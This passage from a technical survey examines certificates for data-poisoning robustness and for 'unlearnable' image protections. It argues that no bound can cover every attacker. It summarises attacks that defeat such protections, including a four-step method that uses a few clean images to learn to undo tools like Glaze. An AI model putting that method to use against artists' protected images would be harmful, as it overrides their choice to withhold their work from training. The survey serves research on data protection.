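Boxes are a poor fit for the parameters that training reaches. Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, allow a more flexible boundary, again for data poisoning. They call parameters safe if poisoning lowers accuracy by no more than a chosen tolerance, and unsafe otherwise. They then look for a barrier certificate, a function $B(\theta)$ with the following properties:

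- $B(\theta)\le0$ for all possible starting weights.
- $B(\theta)>0$ for all unsafe parameters.
- If $B(\theta)\le0$, then $B$ is still at most 0 after one more training step, for every permitted change to the training data.

Training starts where $B\le0$ and cannot leave that region, so it cannot reach unsafe parameters. If all three conditions hold exactly, the guarantee holds at every point.

Taheri and colleagues' definition of safety depends on the time in training, but $B$ depends only on the parameters. An untrained network has chance accuracy, which they count as safe at the start because a clean run would also have chance accuracy then. The same accuracy would be unsafe at the end of training, so the same parameter vector can be safe early and unsafe late. The region $B\le0$ must include the starting weights, so being in it does not by itself show that the final model is accurate.

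In practice no one can check the conditions for every parameter vector. Taheri and colleagues train a neural network to act as $B$, using thousands of poisoned training runs, and then test it on fresh runs. If all the fresh runs satisfy the conditions, then with confidence $1-\alpha$ at most a share $\varepsilon$ of runs drawn in the same way would violate them, provided that the number of fresh runs is at least

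$$\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

This is the formula for the minimum number of draws in the Gaussian certificate, with $1-\varepsilon$ in place of $\bar q$. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the barrier was trained on 2,000 runs and tested on 600. At 99.99% confidence, the violation share is at most 1.5%. With a fifth of the training images poisoned, the certified accuracy is 70% for changes of Euclidean length up to 0.52 per image. In the sampled runs, accuracy stayed at 70% or more for lengths up to 0.61.

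The statistical guarantee covers only scenarios drawn the same way as the test runs. It therefore doesn't cover a poisoner who searches for a harmful change, although Taheri and colleagues describe it as protection against worst-case poisoning. A simpler test without a barrier would support a similar statement about final accuracy. If 600 independent poisoned runs all end above 70%, the same formula gives the same 1.5% limit. The barrier would add a description of the safe region, if someone could verify that description beyond the sampled runs.

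### The sets compared

The pointwise constructions require someone to know or control how the final parameters are produced or used. The watermark verifier adds the noise, the trainer in the poisoning work follows a known procedure, and the person updating a model agrees to keep its parameters in the box. The Gaussian set does not require this knowledge or control, but its guarantee covers only random draws.

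| Construction | Who or what fixes the set | Is the guarantee pointwise? | What enlarges the set | What that costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: Gaussians around a surrogate | The defender chooses the surrogate, noise and radius | No, it holds for a share $q$ of random draws | Heavier noise, or more draws for a larger radius | A bound that reveals less about the data, or much more computing |
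| Bansal and colleagues: ball around a watermarked model | The owner chooses the noise and radius | Yes for the smoothed score, no for the plain score | Heavier noise during training | Test accuracy |
| Sosnin and colleagues and Lorenz and colleagues: box of reachable parameters | The training procedure and the permitted changes to the data | Yes | More permitted changes, more training steps | Fewer certain predictions |
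| Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues: box that meets a requirement | The model's owner states the requirement, and a search finds the box | Yes, for the examples used to compute it | A weaker requirement, or a longer search | A weaker promise, or growth in directions of little use |
| Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker: boxes for replaced training data | The training procedure and the number of replacements | Yes for the loss, but the limit on the gap holds with a chosen confidence | More replacements | A looser limit on the loss |
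| Taheri and colleagues: region behind a barrier | The accuracy tolerance and the sampled training runs | Only if the conditions hold exactly; the tested version allows a small share of violations | A larger accuracy tolerance | A lower certified accuracy |

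## Why no certificate covers every attacker

If a certified set contained every classifier that an attacker could train, any valid bound for it would be too high to be useful. This is true however the defender alters the data or proves the bound.

### A larger set never has a lower bound

For a pointwise guarantee, the lowest valid bound for a set $S$ of parameters is the accuracy of the best classifier in it:

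$$B(S)=\sup_{\theta\in S}A(\theta).$$

If a set $T$ contains $S$, a bound that holds for every classifier in $T$ also holds for every classifier in $S$. The lowest valid bound $B$ therefore satisfies $B(S)\le B(T)$, so enlarging a set never reduces its bound.

Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on PUE-protected CIFAR-10. For a set containing only the ResNet-18 from ordinary training, the lowest valid bound is 10.62%. Adding the classifier trained with MixUp raises it to 24.66%, and adding the one from adversarial training raises it to 85.03%.

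In their conclusion, they hope that future work will extend the certified set to cover the more varied parameters that techniques such as adversarial training produce. But a pointwise certificate that covered their own adversarially trained classifier could not have a bound below 85.03%. The same limit would apply to a certificate with $q=0.9$ if classifiers that accurate made up more than a tenth of the draws from even one Gaussian in the set.

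If the set is the whole parameter space, it contains the classifier that the attacker would have trained on the original images. For a ResNet-18, that classifier has 94.90% accuracy, so every valid bound is at least 94.90%. This minimum is the same for EMN, PUE and no protection, because the defender's alteration changes the published images but not the parameter space, and $A$ depends only on the parameters and the unaltered test images. On the CIFAR-10 test set itself, the only valid bound is 100%, because the recovery search found a ResNet-18 that labels every test image correctly.

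### What happens as the radius grows

The Gaussian construction reaches the same result gradually. As $\eta$ grows with $\sigma$ fixed, $\bar q$ approaches 1, so the certified bound depends on an ever smaller share of the best noisy copies. Suppose that accuracy is at least $a$ in some region of parameter space, and that noisy copies of the surrogate land there with probability $p$. The bound cannot be below $a$ once $1-\bar q$ is less than $p$, which happens when

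$$\eta\ >\ \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-p)-\Phi^{-1}(q)\right).$$

A Gaussian gives every region some probability, so as the radius grows, the bound approaches the best accuracy the architecture can reach on the test set, ignoring sets of zero probability. In the four-step example with $\sigma=1$ and $q=0.9$, 0.13% of draws around the surrogate reach 80% accuracy. The bound is 50% at a radius of 1 and rises to 80%, the maximum, once the radius exceeds 1.72.

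Although the theorem is often loose, no better proof can avoid this rise for at least one common type of network, in which each layer takes weighted sums, adds constants and replaces negative results with zero. In such a network with $L$ layers, multiplying every weight by $c > 1$ and the constants in layer $l$ by $c^l$ multiplies all the final scores by $c^L$, so every label stays the same. Noise with a fixed $\sigma$ is then $c$ times smaller relative to the weights, so even heavy noise need not ruin an accurate classifier if the weights at the centre are large enough.

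If we scale up a clean-trained classifier far enough in this way, nearly all its noisy copies are as accurate as the original. The Gaussian around the scaled classifier is in the certified set once $\eta$ reaches its distance from the surrogate, and any valid bound must then be at least the clean-trained classifier's accuracy.

Published certificates do not show this rise because the procedure uses too few draws to reach it and abstains first. With 1,000 draws and $\sigma=0.25$, it abstains beyond a radius of 0.33. Giving a bound for a centre shifted by 33, the typical distance between two of the ten training runs, would take more than $10^{3{,}860}$ draws. The CIFAR-10 results therefore consist of bounds below 18% followed by abstentions, and they are not evidence that a larger set would also have a low bound.

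Wang and colleagues suggest that if an upper bound still exists at a sufficiently large $\eta$, it can serve as a certificate of the best clean accuracy. An upper bound always exists, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but at large $\eta$ the bound no longer depends on the protected data.

### An algorithm may ignore the data

True Learnability counts only parameters $\hat\theta=\Gamma(D')$ that a learning algorithm $\Gamma$ selects from the protected dataset $D'$, but this restriction does not avoid the problem. Wang and colleagues allow $\Gamma$ to be arbitrary, so it may ignore $D'$ and always return the same stored weights. Any point in parameter space can serve as those weights, so True Learnability counts the whole space and is at least 94.90% for every alteration.

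True Learnability therefore cannot pick out the best alteration. With arbitrary algorithms, all alterations are tied, including the one that leaves the images unchanged.

It is hard to say which algorithms should be excluded for ignoring the data and so not learning. Fine-tuning starts from stored weights and moves them by an amount that depends on the learning rate, so as the rate falls to zero, it gradually becomes the algorithm that returns the stored weights. Excluding all use of stored weights would also exclude pretrained models, which many real attackers use. It would still not exclude adversarial training, which gets 85.03% from the protected images alone, without stored weights.

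The same definition affects the tightness gap, which Wang and colleagues define as True Learnability minus the certified bound and want to keep small. True Learnability is at least 94.90%, so a bound of 13% leaves a gap of over 80 points. Closing the gap would require a bound too high to be reassuring.

### Attackers with other sources of information

Many attackers can get close to the accuracy of a classifier trained on clean data because they have more than the protected images. The most common extra resource is a pretrained model. Li and colleagues measured how its usefulness depends on its pretraining. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three protections: EMN, transferable unlearnable examples (TUE) and their own method, BAIT.

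| Data used for pretraining | EMN | TUE | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.42% | 10.67% | 10.18% |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 28.33% | 49.00% | 9.75% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) | 48.58% | 82.26% | 20.58% |
| ImageNet | 61.82% | 82.72% | 14.40% |

A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet reaches 84.10% accuracy with the original images, so TUE lowers this attacker's accuracy by less than two points. Pretraining on house numbers, which have little in common with the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, helps less. Some pretrained vision transformers, a newer type of network, kept over 90% accuracy on TUE images.

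Li and colleagues also examined how pretrained networks get around EMN. Fine-tuning on EMN images changed a pretrained network's weights about as much as fine-tuning on clean images did, and the network's accuracy on training and test images rose together. The network was therefore learning new, real features from the protected images.

BAIT counters this by making the alteration affect the network's output more than the picture does. Li and colleagues take an image of one class, add the alteration for a second class, and adjust that alteration until a pretrained network labels the image as the second class. The low figures in the last column are good evidence that BAIT works against ordinary fine-tuning. However, heavy JPEG compression raised accuracy to 68.08%, compared with 73.95% for clean images compressed by the same amount. BAIT also offers no protection against an attacker whose pretrained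 model already recognises the ten classes, since that attacker does not need to fine-tune.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have even broader prior knowledge. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) warn in *To See is Not to Learn* that such a model can use this knowledge to infer what a protected sample really shows. If the defender protects only the image, the model can also learn from the accompanying text. The researchers therefore alter both, and report weaker fine-tuned performance across nine open models. They treat the case where the defender knows the attacker's exact model as an upper limit on how well the protection works, and consider it rarely realistic.

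Some attackers have clean data from the same source. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, a classifier trained on a clean 40% of CIFAR-10 reached 88.56% accuracy, and adding the other 60% in protected form made almost no difference. Accuracy fell sharply only when too few clean images remained to train a good classifier. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage of PUE because a few protected images in a clean dataset will not hinder authorised users, but they will not hinder unauthorised users either.

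Protection can still work if the attacker has no clean images of a particular class. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) describes a test in which only the bird images in CIFAR-10 were altered. Accuracy on unaltered bird images fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on the other nine classes was largely unaffected. This kind of protection is better suited to a single face than to a dataset of common objects.

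A small leak can be worth more than a large clean dataset. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *BridgePure*, consider protection tools that anyone can use, such as Glaze, which artists run on their own pictures. The attacker finds a few unprotected images from the same source, for example older posts or photographs that other guests took at a party. The attack then has four steps:

1. Run the unprotected images through the tool to get pairs of the same image with and without protection.
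2. Train a generative model on the pairs to turn protected images back into unprotected ones.
3. Apply this model to the whole protected dataset.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on the result.

With 500 pairs, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, accuracy returned to between 80% and 94%, depending on the protection, compared with 94.01% for the original images. Huang and colleagues needed 10,000 clean images to reach 84.30% without any protected data. Access to the tool explains the difference because it lets the attacker learn how to undo the alteration on images they have never seen in clean form.

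Wang and colleagues exclude this attack from their threat model by assuming that the alteration stays secret. That assumption is acceptable in a proof, but the proof then covers only attackers to whom the alteration has not leaked, and the defender cannot tell which attackers those are.

### Raising the Bayes error instead

Another approach drops the parameter set and tries to make the data itself hard to classify. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, use the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier can have on a given distribution of inputs and labels:

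$$\beta=\mathbb E_x\Big[1-\max_c\,p(c\mid x)\Big].$$

Here $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that an input $x$ has label $c$. If a group of animals look exactly alike in photographs, and half are wolves and half are dogs, no classifier can label more than half of them correctly. Zhang, Sun and colleagues argue that raising the Bayes error lowers the limit on every model's accuracy, regardless of the training algorithm.

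One attack estimates $p(c\mid x)$ for each image from the labels of the other images, giving more weight to those with similar ResNet-18 features. It then changes the images in small steps that raise the estimated Bayes error, within the usual pixel limit of 8/255. In effect, this moves images of different classes closer together in the network's feature space. On CIFAR-10, the estimated Bayes error rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453.

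| Training data and method | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| All original images | 95.12% |
| All altered images | 28.12% |
| All altered images, adversarial training | 74.5% |
| Half original, half altered | 69.68% |
| The original half alone | 91.16% |
| Half original, half protected with EMN | 92.51% |

The alteration clearly harms ordinary training, which reached only 18% to 31% accuracy across five architectures. It also resists adversarial training better than PUE does. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training on original images reached 84.97% accuracy, so the alteration seems to lower this attacker's accuracy by about ten percentage points, though the two set-ups may differ.

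Most protected images add nothing when mixed into a clean dataset, but these reduce accuracy by more than 21 points. An attacker who can tell the clean half from the altered half avoids this loss by discarding the altered half. Extra data therefore cannot lower the best accuracy an attacker could reach, so any bound that covers every algorithm for this mixed dataset must be at least 91.16%.

### Why the Bayes error does not limit clean accuracy

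The Bayes error of the altered data limits a classifier's accuracy on altered data, but the defender wants to limit its accuracy on unaltered data. For example, suppose every input in class 0 is at −1 and every input in class 1 is at +1, so the original Bayes error is zero. The defender moves 40% of each class to 0, where a classifier can only guess, so the Bayes error of the altered data is 20%. But a classifier can still learn from the remaining inputs that −1 means class 0 and +1 means class 1, which makes it 100% accurate on the original data.

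Accuracy on unaltered images can also be low when the Bayes error is low. EMN makes the altered images very easy to classify, so their Bayes error is close to zero. Classifiers trained on them from scratch in the ordinary way reach only about 12% to 24% accuracy on unaltered images, lower than the 28.12% that Zhang, Sun and colleagues obtained by raising the Bayes error. A Bayes error of 0.2453 would not explain that 28.12% either, because it would allow an accuracy of 75.5%.

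One inequality does connect the two datasets. Let $D$ be the original distribution, $D'$ the altered one, and $\mathrm{TV}(D,D')$ the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. Every classifier $h$ then satisfies

$$A_D(h)\ \le\ 1-\beta_{D'}+\mathrm{TV}(D,D').$$

In the small example, the right-hand side is $1-0.2+0.4$, or 120%, so it rules out no accuracy. The limit is below 100% only if the Bayes error exceeds the distance between the distributions, and then the original data must also have a Bayes error above zero. The original CIFAR-10 images allow an accuracy of at least 95.12%, and altering the published copies cannot change that.

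The true Bayes error of the altered images is also probably well below 0.2453. Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier, including a person, could achieve, so a value of 0.2453 would mean that nobody could label more than 75.5% of the altered photographs correctly, even though the changes are too small to notice. The estimate more likely measures how much the classes overlap in the features of one ResNet-18, which discards information that people and other networks can use.

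Zhang, Sun and colleagues prove that their estimate approaches the true value as the number of images $n$ grows, but one term in the error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n s^d}$. Here $d$ is the number of features and $s$ is the width of the neighbourhood used for the estimate. With $s=0.5$ and 100 features, $n$ must be about $10^{30}$ for $n s^d$ to reach 1.

The theorem behind the phrase "provably increases" states only that the estimate after the procedure is at least as high as before, so it would hold even if the estimate stayed the same. The proof also has a gap, because it relies on a lemma that requires a limit on how fast the gradient changes, but it shows only that the gradient's size is limited.

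The difference matters because the estimate has a kink wherever two classes tie for the highest probability, and the procedure pushes images towards such ties. For example, the function $-|x|$ has such a kink at zero. An uphill step of 0.1 from $x=0.01$ lands at $x=-0.09$, and the function's value falls from −0.01 to −0.09. The defender can repair the guarantee by keeping the original images whenever the estimate falls, but a guarantee about the estimate still does not limit an attacker's accuracy.

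### What a proof can limit

A useful proof has to exclude some attackers by limiting their parameters, their data or their information.

A limit on parameters is most useful where someone can enforce it. In federated learning, the central server could reject any weights outside a certified region, and a pointwise bound would then hold for all the weights it accepted. No one can enforce such a limit on a stranger who downloads photographs to train a classifier.

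A guarantee that limits data would cover attackers who have at most $m$ clean images and use a specified kind of training. Certificates against poisoning use a comparable limit, but for a trainer who knows the procedure. The guarantee's bound could not be lower than the accuracy achievable with $m$ clean images alone, so it would be informative only for small $m$. Zhang, Chen and colleagues recommend measuring how much additional data, adaptation, computation or querying an attacker needs to recover a usable model. Defenders can make these measurements now, but each one shows only what a known attack needs, and another attack may need less.

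A limit on information could cover every algorithm. Describe what the attacker already knows as a probability distribution over possible labelling rules $F$, and let $a_0$ be the best average accuracy they can get from that knowledge alone. If $I(F;D')$ is the mutual information between the true rule and the published data, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives

$$\text{average accuracy}\ \le\ a_0+\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(F;D')}$$

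for any way of using the data, with $I$ in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The bound needs no assumption about architecture, training or computing power. But to guarantee that the data adds at most ten points, $I$ must be no more than 0.02 nats, or about 0.03 bits. The answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries 1 bit.

Labelled photographs carry far more information than a well-informed attacker needs. Suppose a pretrained model already sorts photographs into the right ten groups, but the attacker does not know which name belongs to which group. Guessing the names at random gives 10% accuracy on average. The missing information is $\log_2(10!)$, or about 22 bits, which nine labelled photographs from different classes supply. Protected photographs would also work if the model still sorted them correctly. To stop this attacker, the defender would have to withhold the labels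 or alter the photographs so heavily that the model could no longer sort them.
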